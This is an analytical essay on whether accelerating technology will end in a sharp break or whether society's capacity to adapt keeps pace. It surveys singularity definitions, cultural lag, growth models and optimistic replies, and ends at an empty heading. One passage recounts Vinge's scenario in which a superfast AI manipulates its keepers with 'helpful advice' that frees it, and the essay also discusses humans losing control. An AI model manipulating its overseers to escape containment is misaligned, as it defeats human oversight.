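# Does accelerating technology end in a sharp break, or does society's ability to adapt keep pace?

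## What the question means

Some writers think technological change will keep speeding up until people and institutions can no longer cope, and that history will then break sharply with the past. Others think the ability to cope grows with technology, or that technology can change a society only as fast as people adopt it. Both camps use words such as "acceleration", "adaptation" and "singularity" in several senses, and some of their apparent disagreement is only about words.

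### Fast change and accelerating change

Technological acceleration means that the rate at which technology changes rises over time. Change can be fast without accelerating. A car going from 30 to 50 kilometres an hour is accelerating, even though it is slower than a car at a steady 120. People who are used to a fast, steady pace of change are in a different position from people who face a pace that keeps rising.

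Growth by doubling can be described as either accelerating or steady, depending on how it is measured. *Can Intelligence Explode?*, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), puts the doubling time of computing power at about a year and a half. Measured in calculations per second, progress appears to accelerate, because each doubling adds more than the one before it. Measured in percentages, the growth rate is constant. An office that replaces its machines whenever new ones are twice as powerful does so every eighteen months, in the first decade and in the fifth.

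That ambiguity disappears when the doubling time itself shrinks. Hutter repeats an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third takes six months. The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4), so on paper an unlimited number of doublings fits in before the fourth year ends. A constant doubling time, however short, allows only a finite number of doublings before any given date.

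### Adaptive capacity, coping capacity and response time

Adaptive capacity is the ability of people and institutions to notice a change, absorb it, respond to it and plan for later ones. Coping capacity is the short-term part of this, the ability to get through a disruption and recover from it. For example, a hospital copes with an outbreak by calling in extra staff. A country uses the longer-term part of its adaptive capacity when it trains more nurses and sets up better monitoring before the next outbreak.

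The distinction comes from research on how communities withstand disasters. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) uses it to judge how well a country could withstand harm from advanced AI, scoring the two capacities separately. Coping capacity covers what helps immediately after a shock, such as stockpiles of medicines against a biological attack or the rate at which organisations install security patches. Adaptive capacity covers measures that work over years, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or training future security specialists. The framework also has a category for vulnerability, meaning background conditions like poverty or weak public services that expose a society to harm.

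Coping and longer-term adaptation can conflict. Coping usually means restoring what was there before, while adaptation can mean giving it up. A government could become very good at recovering from cyberattacks and therefore put off replacing the old systems that attackers keep getting into.

When Gandhi and colleagues tried their scheme on Australia, they found it hard to say whether its results were good enough, because they had no defined ideal to compare them with. More data alone seems unlikely to solve this, since a given amount of capacity is adequate or inadequate only in relation to the demands it has to meet. The scheme also assesses a country at one point in time, as its designers acknowledge, so a single assessment cannot show whether capacity is growing, or how fast.

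The more useful measure here is response time, the time from the appearance of a new technology or harm to an effective response. It includes the time taken to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and carry that out, so a delay at any stage lengthens the whole. It ends when the response works, which may be long after the response is announced. If scientists develop a vaccine in months and health services take five years to deliver it, the response time is more than five years.

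### What people have meant by "singularity"

Writers who expect a break often call it a singularity. Stanislaw Ulam (1958) used the word in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, where he recalled a conversation with his late friend and colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was bringing to human life. Ulam wrote that humanity seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

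Ulam reports the remark in one sentence, without an argument, among other recollections of von Neumann's conversation. The sentence contains no date, no mechanism and no mention of intelligent machines. Ulam also records that von Neumann correctly guessed most of the political and military events around the Second World War, but wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely soon after it. The remark is good evidence that the idea existed in the 1950s, but little evidence that it is true.

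The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later popularized the word "singularity", tying it to the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones. Other writers then used it for so many ideas that Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings.

| Sandberg's label | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
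| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter, in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds more intelligent than human ones appear |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict from present knowledge |
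| Phase transition | Society, or life itself, shifts to a new form of organisation |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both the payoffs and the instability, until a crisis comes |
| Inflexion point | Growth that had been speeding up begins to slow down |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinite within a finite time |

Some of these meanings nearly contradict each other. Some writers use the term for accelerating change, while others use it for an inflexion point, which is where acceleration ends. Sandberg adds that the event might be local or global, and might take place on the timescale of computers or of history. Most authors, including Vinge, combine several meanings, and some critics would rather drop the term.

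The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar complaint earlier, when Robin Hanson invited comments on Vinge's idea in 1998 (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Bostrom pointed out that "singularity" covers at least three separate claims. Verticality is the claim that technological progress will at some point become so fast that its graph looks close to vertical. Superintelligence is the claim that minds far more capable than human ones will exist. Unpredictability is the claim that people today can know almost nothing about what happens past a certain point. Suppose progress goes vertical and superintelligence arrives, but people turn out to have predicted much of the result. Bostrom asked whether that would mean there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. He thought the question was purely verbal, but worth settling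 so that people don't misunderstand each other.

Yudkowsky went further in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group on AI risk. He wrote that the core claims of the three main schools support each other, but their strong versions tend to conflict (MIRI, 2007). For example, if the strong form of unpredictability is true, nobody can predict the future by extending a smooth curve to a date several decades ahead. A smooth curve also leaves no room for a sudden surge.

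People who expect institutions to fail and people who expect a steep but continuous climb can evidently both use the word "singularity". Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, argued that all careful accounts share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, but some people accept only some of these. Eden's own example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity because he sees no reason to treat this step as more important, on a cosmic scale, than earlier steps toward complexity. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity was already happening, and also that the transition was one exponential curve with no single decisive tipping point.

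### Four kinds of break

A "discontinuity" is a sharp break after which earlier trends, expectations or means of control no longer hold. This term also needs clarifying, because people use it for four different things.

**In the strict mathematical sense, a singularity occurs when a quantity becomes infinite in a finite time.** *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) contrasts a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, with a strong one, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity by a definite date. Hutter, who defines a singularity as infinite change in finite time, thinks the laws of physics will probably rule it out, and Sandberg found few if any writers who consider it plausible. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge explained that he had borrowed the word from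 mathematics for a place where some regularity disappears, which need not be a place where anything becomes infinite. Equations that run to infinity can also still be informative about the period before they fail, so it is a mistake to dismiss the whole debate because nothing physical becomes infinite.

**The rate of change jumps.** Here growth rises to a much higher rate but stays finite. Hutter cites estimates by the economist Hanson that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, about every 900 years after farming began, and about every fifteen years in the industrial era. These jumps look like sharp breaks on a chart of human history. But in the farming era a doubling took some thirty generations, so no farmer could have lived through one. The growth rate can therefore jump without anyone having trouble keeping up.

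**Prediction fails.** In the talk just mentioned, Vinge also drew on physics, where a singularity is a place where the rules change profoundly, and he described what lies beyond as intrinsically harder to know. Bostrom doubted the stronger claim that nothing beyond it can be predicted. In a comment that *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) reproduces, he argued that one might predict a good deal about the world after a singularity by working out what values the creators of the first superintelligence will have. He also pointed out that if nobody can know anything about what follows, nobody has a reason to try to steer events, since no one could tell which actions would help. A limit on prediction also depends on who is predicting. In *Re: Black Goo*, a mailing-list post, Bostrom (1997) wrote that on this definition the singularity would not occur for him if he found a way to make a meaningful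 prediction, even amid immensely accelerated change.

**Control or functioning fails.** People lose the ability to steer events, or the institutions they rely on stop doing their jobs. For example, safety checks no longer catch dangers, courts settle disputes too late to matter, or workers run out of savings before they find new work. This category includes Sandberg's "complexity disaster" and the runaway beyond any hope of control that Vinge (1993) imagined in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Control can fail while functioning continues, or the reverse. An economy might run smoothly even though humans no longer made any of its important decisions, and a government might keep full legal authority over services that had collapsed.

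The dispute over coping is mainly about this failure of control or functioning. The other kinds of break matter to it when they would cause such a failure, and often they would not. Farmers manage, for example, even though nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead. Failure is also possible when events are predictable, since a town may know to the hour when a flood will crest and still not have enough sandbags.

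Sandberg describes a case in which change looks sudden without accelerating. In it, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from a very low start. Observers who pay little attention to differences among weak machines would notice nothing for a long time. When machines then crossed the fairly narrow human range, the change would look sudden, and people might well be unprepared for it.

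Even a break in the strict mathematical sense does not necessarily imply the other kinds. According to *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, once the strong singularity occurs, every other kind has occurred too. This is correct if the other kinds are thresholds on the same scale, since a quantity that goes to infinity passes every finite value on the way. It does not follow for breaks in what people can see or manage. Hutter considers humans who watch a society of ever faster software minds from outside. He concludes that the humans would see thinking speed up and then a transformation of matter that made no sense to them, but would never witness an infinite intelligence.

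### Speed relative to response

Speed alone settles nothing. What matters is how fast things change compared with how fast people can respond.

Suppose a new kind of household chemical reaches the shops every four years, and a safety agency that can study only one at a time needs three years to test each and set limits. The agency keeps up. If the chemicals arrive every two years instead, six arrive over twelve years and the agency can finish four at most. The pace in that case is perfectly steady, and the pile of untested products grows all the same. If better laboratory methods then cut the agency's work to eighteen months, it keeps up again, at twice the original speed of change. (Whether a growing pile ends in a sudden failure or only in worse and worse service is a further question, and it takes formal models to answer it.)

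Hutter's software society is an extreme case of this. If everything in it speeds up uniformly, including its inhabitants' thoughts, they may not feel any explosion, because a year's worth of invention still takes them what feels like a year to absorb. Humans outside would still think at their old speed. Hutter supposes that they could at first record events and study them in slow motion, but would fall further behind until their recording equipment failed them too. Vinge distinguished two versions of his scenario by their speed relative to human planning, though both could end with equally capable machines. In a "soft takeoff" the transition takes years, and people may argue about when it began. A "hard takeoff" might take less than 100 hours and come with no obvious warning, and Vinge thought it quite possibly beyond any rational planning.

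For the same reason, predicting when very capable AI will arrive does not answer the question. Someone may expect it in two years and think institutions will adjust, or expect it in forty and think institutions will still be unprepared.

Response times also differ from person to person, so the same change can be a break for some people and gradual for others. Suppose a bank spends ten years moving its services from the counter to a phone app, then closes the last branch in a small town. A customer who started using the app early has learned it a feature at a time and barely notices the closure. Her neighbour, who has no smartphone and pays his bills in cash at the counter, notices no change until the branch closes, and then he can't pay them without help. The share of customers using the app rises by a few points a year throughout, so a chart of it would show no break.

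## The view that change will outrun our ability to cope

The worry that society falls behind its machines is older than the computer. The American sociologist William Ogburn developed this idea in 1922 and called it "cultural lag". He separated material culture, meaning tools, machines, buildings and goods, from adaptive culture, meaning the laws, customs and institutions through which people live with them. New machines usually come first, and the laws and customs follow years later. In between, people live under rules that suited older machines.

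Ogburn's main test was workplace accidents. An injured American worker had to sue his employer for negligence, and the employer could escape liability by showing, for example, that a fellow worker had caused the accident. This did limited harm while industry was small. Ogburn judged that sometime between 1850 and 1870 factories, mines and railways began injuring enough people to justify automatic compensation, and that the states adjusted satisfactorily only around 1915, a lag of about half a century. Assuming that accident rates had been as high all along as in his later figures, he calculated that about 300,000 men in industrial jobs died in accidents between 1870 and 1910.

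Ogburn knew that such a measurement depended heavily on judgement. Industry grew gradually, so nobody can say exactly when the old rules stopped suiting it, and any arrangement starts to look outdated once somebody thinks of a better one. His comparison between countries is stronger evidence. Germany had a compensation scheme by 1884, and the United States was the last of the large western nations to adopt one, so for about thirty years American legislators could have copied an existing law. Ogburn's explanations for such delays were largely political. Most state legislatures met only every other year, the workers who needed the law were one group among many, and richer people would have to pay for reforms of this kind. Countries with similar industrial machinery responded decades apart, which suggests that much of the American lag was avoidable.

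Ogburn's theory of invention makes the idea more alarming. *William Fielding Ogburn*, a short account of his work, explains that inventors combine things that already exist, so the stock of inventions tends to grow exponentially. Ten inventions allow 45 pairings, and twenty allow 190. Most pairings are useless, so this is a reason to expect inventions to lead to more inventions, but it doesn't show how quickly. If inventions keep coming faster and adjustments do not, unfinished adjustments pile up. Ogburn thought this might continue until society changed many of its arrangements at once, which he suggested calling a "revolution", though he did not consider his analysis good enough for a definite prediction. He imagined this break as a way of catching up, whereas most later writers have imagined people losing control of events.

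### From lag to runaway

The futurist Alvin Toffler later brought the idea to a mass audience as "future shock", but Vinge (1993) gave it a new mechanism in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which compares how fast animals, humans and machines could solve problems. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads. Machines that did the same at much higher speeds would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left other animals. Vinge expected "a throwing away of all the previous rules", perhaps very quickly, since the new minds would design still better ones in less time.

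Vinge also looked for early signs of the break. When he began writing fiction, a radical idea took decades to become commonplace, and by 1993 the delay seemed to him more like eighteen months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. He compared the break to the shock wave that forms when airflow passes a critical speed. Engineers can calculate that speed from the properties of the air. Vinge offered no such calculation for society, so his comparison gives no reason to think that society has a similar threshold.

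In a bracketed remark in the same essay, Vinge wrote that without superhuman minds, the result of ever faster progress would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". So Vinge, who did more than any other writer to popularise the singularity, did not think that a widening gap between inventing technology and absorbing it would be enough to produce one.

Many general readers know a version of this view from *Thank You for Being Late* (2016), by the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman. WorkingNation's *Thomas Friedman*, a report on a talk he gave in Aspen, describes how Astro Teller of Google X, Google's lab for experimental projects, drew him a graph in which the curve for technology rises past the curve for human adaptation. Gizmodo's *I Swear to God This Is a Real Graph* ridiculed the drawing because it never defines technology, its rate of change or human adaptability.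 That complaint is fair, because the two curves have no common unit and the point where they cross is therefore arbitrary.

Teller's two figures are more useful than his graph because both are in years and can be compared. According to a passage from Friedman quoted in service-science.info's *Book*, understanding a new technology and building laws and regulations around it takes ten to fifteen years, while the technology may come and go in five to seven. By those figures, the rules would arrive three to ten years after the technology has disappeared. But if both durations stay the same, the delay doesn't grow. Rules also often remain useful after the products that prompted them are gone. A speed limit written for one generation of cars works for the next because the danger is the same. Teller's figures therefore matter most where each generation of technology brings a new kind of problem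 that people have to understand from scratch.

Teller rejected both slowing technology down and giving up on regulation, and said the only adequate response was to increase society's ability to adapt. He evidently thought that ability could grow, and he did not conclude that a break was coming.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the most careful modern version of this view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They ask the reader to imagine every discovery, invention and new political idea from 1925 to 2025 arriving in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. People walk on the moon in 1929. Thirty newly independent countries write constitutions within a year, and the world comes close to an accidental nuclear war more than once a year on average.

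If the Cuban missile crisis had lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days, President Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. The president's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course. This is one participant's opinion of one crisis, but it is good evidence that the extra days mattered, because he knew which options they had considered first.

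A speed-up would change little if people's own thoughts sped up too, as in Hutter's software society. But people would not speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also imagine a century that takes the usual hundred years, but in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Technology changes as much as it did in the real century, and people have about a tenth of the time to think about it.

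They give several reasons why high-stakes decisions would stay slow:

- Human brains, and the conversations through which people learn and reach agreement, are hard to speed up.
- Institutions have schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least fifteen days ahead, and its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results, in the middle of a pandemic.
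- Institutions learn by trial and error, often over a human lifetime. An agency usually finds out that a rule is bad by watching it fail, and in a compressed decade the next problem would arrive before the results of the last attempt were in.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that very capable AI advisers might help a lot, but they still expect human brains and institutions' schedules to limit how fast people can make good decisions.

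The speed-up would also be uneven. They expect the fastest progress where researchers can work by pure reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and slower progress where experiments are expensive or take a long time, as in particle physics and drug development. This matters for coping because a danger can come from a fast field while the remedy depends on a slow one. Computer-aided design of dangerous biological agents might race ahead, for instance, while any new medicine against them still had to go through trials in people. (Making such an agent takes laboratory work too, so the attacker would not escape every delay.)

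*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a similar point about AI that helps build better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (September 2026) distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the wider economy. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would show up in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check quickly, while messier fields moved slowly. A computer security agency might then face many new problems in the same year that a housing agency noticed nothing, so a single curve for "technology" wouldn't describe either agency's situation.

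In the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues say that regulators, democratic procedures, legal frameworks and infrastructure might all lag behind rapidly accelerating AI. They add that faster transitions may do more harm. They give the example of the "China shock", when American workers and towns had to adjust to a rapid rise in Chinese imports, and some economists think a slower change would have done less harm. They also suggest that fast change could temporarily give political elites more practical power, which they could use to capture the institutions meant to restrain them. These are informed guesses, worded as possibilities, and they don't follow from the paper's equations, which describe AI progress and have no term for institutions.

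### What the argument has to assume

None of these writers sets the whole case out as a list, but it seems to require four premises:

1. Technology accelerates.
2. Some parts of coping run at nearly fixed speeds.
3. When the gap between the two is large enough, people lose understanding or control.
4. They lose it suddenly.

The first two premises imply only a growing gap. For example, a court might be able to settle 1,000 cases a year, while new technologies bring it 1,000 cases in the first year and 10 per cent more each year after that. By the end of the tenth year, nearly 6,000 cases are waiting, which is almost six years' work. The service has become terrible, but it worsened gradually, and no year stands out as the one in which the court broke down.

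To get a break, one has to add something that changes when the gap reaches a certain size. Suppose the evidence in these cases survives for only five years. During the tenth year the queue passes five years' work, and from then on every newly filed case will come to judgment after its evidence has gone. The court sits as often as before, and the queue grows as smoothly as before, but its judgments on those cases will be worthless. The five-year limit does all the work here, and it has nothing to do with the rate at which cases arrive. (Some systems also have a critical rate, a speed of change above which they can no longer keep up at all.)

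Of the writers above, MacAskill and Moorhouse come closest to supplying such a threshold. They stress decisions that are hard to reverse, such as how to handle new weapons of mass destruction or who gets to control the most powerful AI. A government that is slightly too slow on an ordinary matter can correct itself the following year, but it may not get that chance in a nuclear crisis, so even a modest gap could end in a sharp break. Capture of institutions by elites would work differently, because the gap would weaken the bodies that are supposed to close it and make society more likely to fall further behind. Both mechanisms are plausible, but they make a break possible at certain points rather than showing that acceleration in general must end in one.

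The second premise also needs care, because "nearly fixed" covers both biological limits and rules. Nobody can make a human brain think ten times faster. But the fifteen-day notice for a meeting and the legislature that sits every other year are rules, which people can change, although that also takes time. Ogburn's comparison with Germany suggests that much of the real delay can be removed. Still, a large enough speed-up could outweigh whatever delay people manage to remove. If technology moved ten times faster and the law did not, Ogburn's half-century lag would span what used to be five hundred years of technological change. Even if lawmakers cut the lag to twenty years, it would still span what used to be two hundred years of change.

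### When more time would not help

Vinge also described a way of losing control that does not come from a shortage of time. A mind like a human one but much faster, which he called "weakly superhuman", would already be hard to contain. If it ran a million times faster than its keepers, it could think for ten years while about five minutes passed for them, and he was sure that sooner or later it would offer "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.

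"Strong superhumanity" would differ from human intelligence in kind, not just in speed. Vinge asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. Slowing a conversation about mortgages to a tenth of its normal speed would not let a dog follow it, either. If some machines were as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, longer consultations, faster courts and better-staffed agencies would do little to help people understand those machines, even if they changed slowly.

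The two routes call for different evidence. Faster vaccine approvals or quicker security patches bear on the first, since they show whether people can respond in less time, but they have little bearing on the second. Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow. He also admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, which makes the second route difficult to argue for or against. The comparison with dogs may be misleading too, because people, unlike dogs, can ask for an explanation in simpler terms, though it is unclear whether that would be enough to keep them in control.

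### How much acceleration is enough

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the first premise. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues against the claim that self-improving AI will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it.

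One reason technological progress may not keep accelerating is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chipmakers kept up with Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 only by adding money and people as the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. A second reason is that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps in a program can become faster without limit and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole program can become only ten times faster. A third reason is that there are physical limits on energy, materials and the size of components. Finally, results tend to grow much more slowly than the resources behind them. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing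 power brought only linear gains.

Thorstad also warns against assuming that a steep curve will continue. A well-known 1960 model fitted past world population growth and implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. By that year, the population was instead growing more slowly than it had in the 1960s.

One part of Thorstad's case is now weaker. He invited his opponents to name a measure related to intelligence that showed a consistent exponential rise, and wrote that nobody had offered a plausible one. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to a reasonable candidate, the length of task that AI models can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled human. The evaluation organisation METR had found that this length was doubling about every seven months. This is the kind of measure Thorstad asked for, but it cannot show how long the growth will last, which was his main concern.

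Recent evidence supports him on the narrow question of whether AI progress can already keep speeding itself up. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each additional point on a composite index of AI capability would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive for the process to sustain itself without extra people or computing power. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained sixteen points. If the gain was spread evenly, it was about 9 per cent a point (1.09 multiplied by itself sixteen times is about 4), which is below the 15 per cent needed. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point was probably lower. They also find that the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration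 in the near future.

Even then, the acceleration might be brief. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of the work of building models but the other parts limit overall progress. If two stages each account for half the cost and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling.

The usual reply to Thorstad is that coping could fail long before growth became unlimited. He leaves room for this himself. In a footnote he sets aside weaker economic claims as contentious but worth serious consideration, and he grants that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Whether a century of progress counts as a jump is debatable, but it is a finite amount, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate what it would take. They use a standard equation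 from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, so adding researchers helps less than proportionally because some of them duplicate each other's work. They set β at 2.4, so each advance makes the next one harder, and the calculation therefore already includes Thorstad's point about good ideas. For technology to immediately start growing ten times faster, research effort has to rise about 21.5-fold, because 21.5 to the power 0.75 is about 10. To hold that pace for ten years while ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year, or about 29-fold over the decade. The total increase is about 620-fold. If effort grows at a steady rate over the decade instead, it has to roughly double every year.

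In their cautious scenario, training runs have stopped getting bigger and AI does not speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year in the decade after it matches human research effort, or about ten million times in all. Even when they raise the increase needed for a century of progress in a decade to 10,000-fold, to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they conclude that such progress is more likely than not.

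However, the margin depends heavily on the form of the equation. MacAskill and Moorhouse say in a note that additional researchers might run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. In one simple version of that idea, the same ten-million-fold increase brings technology growth to 19.6 per cent a year, above the 15 per cent needed for a tenfold speed-up. That version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and with that difficulty included, they no longer think the case is clear. The reply to Thorstad is therefore stronger against diminishing returns than against bottlenecks.

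Bottlenecks are also the main reason to think that responses will be slow, so anyone who expects a growing gap has to explain why bottlenecks would hold back responses more than technology. A fairly good explanation is that progress in technology as a whole is roughly an average across fields, so a surge in computing can make up for a standstill in particle physics. A response to a particular danger is a series of steps, and if one of them is a public hearing that takes a month, faster laboratory work cannot make up for the delay. This explanation is weaker for any single technology, which also has to go through a series of steps before anyone can use it.

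The argument is also weaker if it assumes only a finite speed-up. Growth without limit would overrun any fixed response time, but the effect of a tenfold speed-up depends heavily on which responses can become ten times faster too. The Food and Drug Administration might cut its month-long wait to three days if the notice rule were changed, but Kennedy's advisers would still have had only 31 hours to decide.

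## The view that the ability to cope grows with innovation

Jason Crawford, an American writer on the history of progress, agrees that change comes faster and faster, but he argues that people adapt faster and faster too, because the advances that speed up invention also help them spot problems and deal with them. The argument for a coming break assumes that people respond to change at a nearly fixed speed, which Crawford thinks is wrong.

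Part of his case is that scientists constantly measure things nobody used to measure, so they can find a problem before it does much damage. When new chemicals began to thin the ozone layer, researchers noticed and forecast the effects before the harm became widespread. He also argues that people are better able to respond to a danger once it is found. News of it now crosses the world instantly, and journalists think it their duty to spread it. Planes and ships can take people and supplies almost anywhere, and factories with a reliable supply of energy can make large amounts of whatever people need.

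Suppose a company sells a bad batch of infant formula. In 1900, parents in each town would have known only that their own children were ill, and perhaps nobody would have connected the illness with the tins. Today a laboratory can identify the contaminant in days, the company can look up which shops received the batch, and parents can read the warning on their phones. People can respond far faster than they could in 1900, even though they are no cleverer.

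Better science mainly helps people notice and understand a problem sooner, while better transport and manufacturing help them carry out a remedy faster. Crawford says much less about the step in between, deciding what to do.

Crawford's mechanisms also show only that people respond faster than they used to. He makes a stronger claim, that people seem to have become better at adapting even relative to the pace of change. He bases this on a handful of historical comparisons, which he says he thought of off the top of his head and may have chosen with some bias. He accepts that the trend may not continue, and that change might soon accelerate more than the ability to adapt does. But he thinks this would reverse a long trend rather than worsen an old problem.

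If he is right about the past, anyone who predicts a break has to explain what will be different this time. MacAskill and Moorhouse's explanation is that AI would speed up research without speeding up the people who must decide what to do about the results.

### Garreau's Prevail scenario

The journalist Joel Garreau developed a looser version of this optimism in his 2005 book *Radical Evolution*, which describes three stories about the future. In "Heaven", which he associates with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, accelerating technology conquers disease, ignorance and even death. In "Hell", which he associates with the computer scientist Bill Joy, it destroys humanity. In both, humanity's fate follows from the smooth curve of computing power. In the book's sixth chapter, "Prevail", Garreau proposes a third story, in which technology may follow a smooth curve but human affairs do not.

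Garreau bases this on what he calls humanity's "uncanny history of muddling through". He compares the other two stories to the predictions of Malthusians, who expected industrial development to lead to starvation, but the eventual problem was obesity. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, also uses the phrase "muddling through". He argues that people usually resist a new technology at first, then adjust to it and finally take it for granted. He concludes that governments should generally let innovators proceed without asking permission.

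Garreau admits that the Prevail scenario rests on faith in human stubbornness and doesn't specify how people will succeed. He writes that an unkind critic might say it assumes a very large miracle, while a kinder critic might say it assumes many millions of small ones.

He names two critical uncertainties: whether technology will keep accelerating smoothly, and whether smooth acceleration in technology would produce smooth change in human culture. He also lists early signs that Prevail is coming true. Some involve technology falling short of its promoters' expectations, as when Moore's law hits physical limits, software fails to keep up with hardware, or supposedly inevitable inventions take much longer than expected. Others involve people holding technology back, as when countries consider some technologies worth stopping, or researchers abandon topics they think are too dangerous. Another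 sign is a lack of correlation between exponential change in technology and the development of society.

Garreau's signs would be poor evidence for Crawford's view. The end of Moore's law would make it easier for institutions to cope even if they had not improved. Successful restraint would show that people can respond, but not that they respond faster than they used to. If adaptation did keep pace with very fast technology, none of these signs need appear.

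The main voice in the chapter, the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, does not hold Crawford's view either. Lanier sees a long, gradual improvement in how well people can connect with one another, which began with spoken language and continued through writing, drama, the telephone and the internet. He tells Garreau that he does not think this improvement is exponential or accelerating. He doubts a singularity because, in his view, technology's impact on society isn't exponential, even if the technology is. So he expects people to manage because the demands on them will grow slowly. If those demands began to grow as fast as the technology, the gradual improvement he describes would fall behind.

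Lanier's doubts about technology came partly from his experience with software. Programs become buggier as they grow, and he argued that if code stayed much the same, super-smart microscopic robots would run for only nanoseconds between crashes. Kurzweil answered that the value of software was doubling about every six years, which is slower than hardware but still exponential. This part of Lanier's case has aged badly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says AI systems are now more capable and efficient at software development than the vast majority of engineers (Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*). Lanier's larger point about impact could still be right, since society need not change as fast as software improves.

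### A second curve

Ten years after the book, Garreau moved closer to Crawford's view. In *Stratfor on How Machines Could Affect Human Life*, an essay for the analysis company, Garreau (2015) concedes that the gap will keep widening if people wait for congressional committees to solve problems at their usual pace. But he asks readers to suppose that informal, bottom-up responses are also increasing rapidly, along "a second curve", which is the acceleration Lanier declined to claim. In that case, Garreau writes, "we have a shot".

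His most striking example is United Airlines Flight 93, one of the four planes hijacked on 11 September 2001. In under an hour, a small group on board used the plane's phones to work out what was happening and stopped the hijackers from reaching their target, which the air force and the White House had not managed to do. Everyone on the plane died. The case shows that ordinary people with good communications can respond before any official does. But the passengers faced an obvious danger, were all in the same place and needed nobody's permission. People who want to deal with a harmful chemical or a dangerous AI system rarely have those advantages.

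Garreau also credits the printing press, which arrived in Europe around 1450, with making the Enlightenment, democracy and modern science possible. Crawford cites it as an example of poor adaptation, because it helped fuel more than a century of religious wars. Both can be right, because the press greatly increased Europeans' ability to solve problems over several centuries, but in the first two it also gave them more conflict than they could handle. An invention may therefore improve a society's ability to cope too late to help with the trouble it causes.

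Garreau cites eBay, Wikipedia and Twitter as modern evidence for the second curve. Very large numbers of people coordinate on these sites without much central direction. The sites show new forms of cooperation, but he does not measure whether they help people solve problems faster.

Garreau's other evidence is that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for seventy years. Pessimists such as Joy attribute this to luck, and Garreau replies that a species that has been lucky for so long may be making its own luck. The record is good evidence against a very high annual risk, but it is consistent with both skilful management and good luck. Even if the chance of nuclear use had been 1 per cent every year, there would still have been about a 49 per cent chance of getting through seventy years without it (0.99 to the seventieth power).

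### Keeping up by merging with machines

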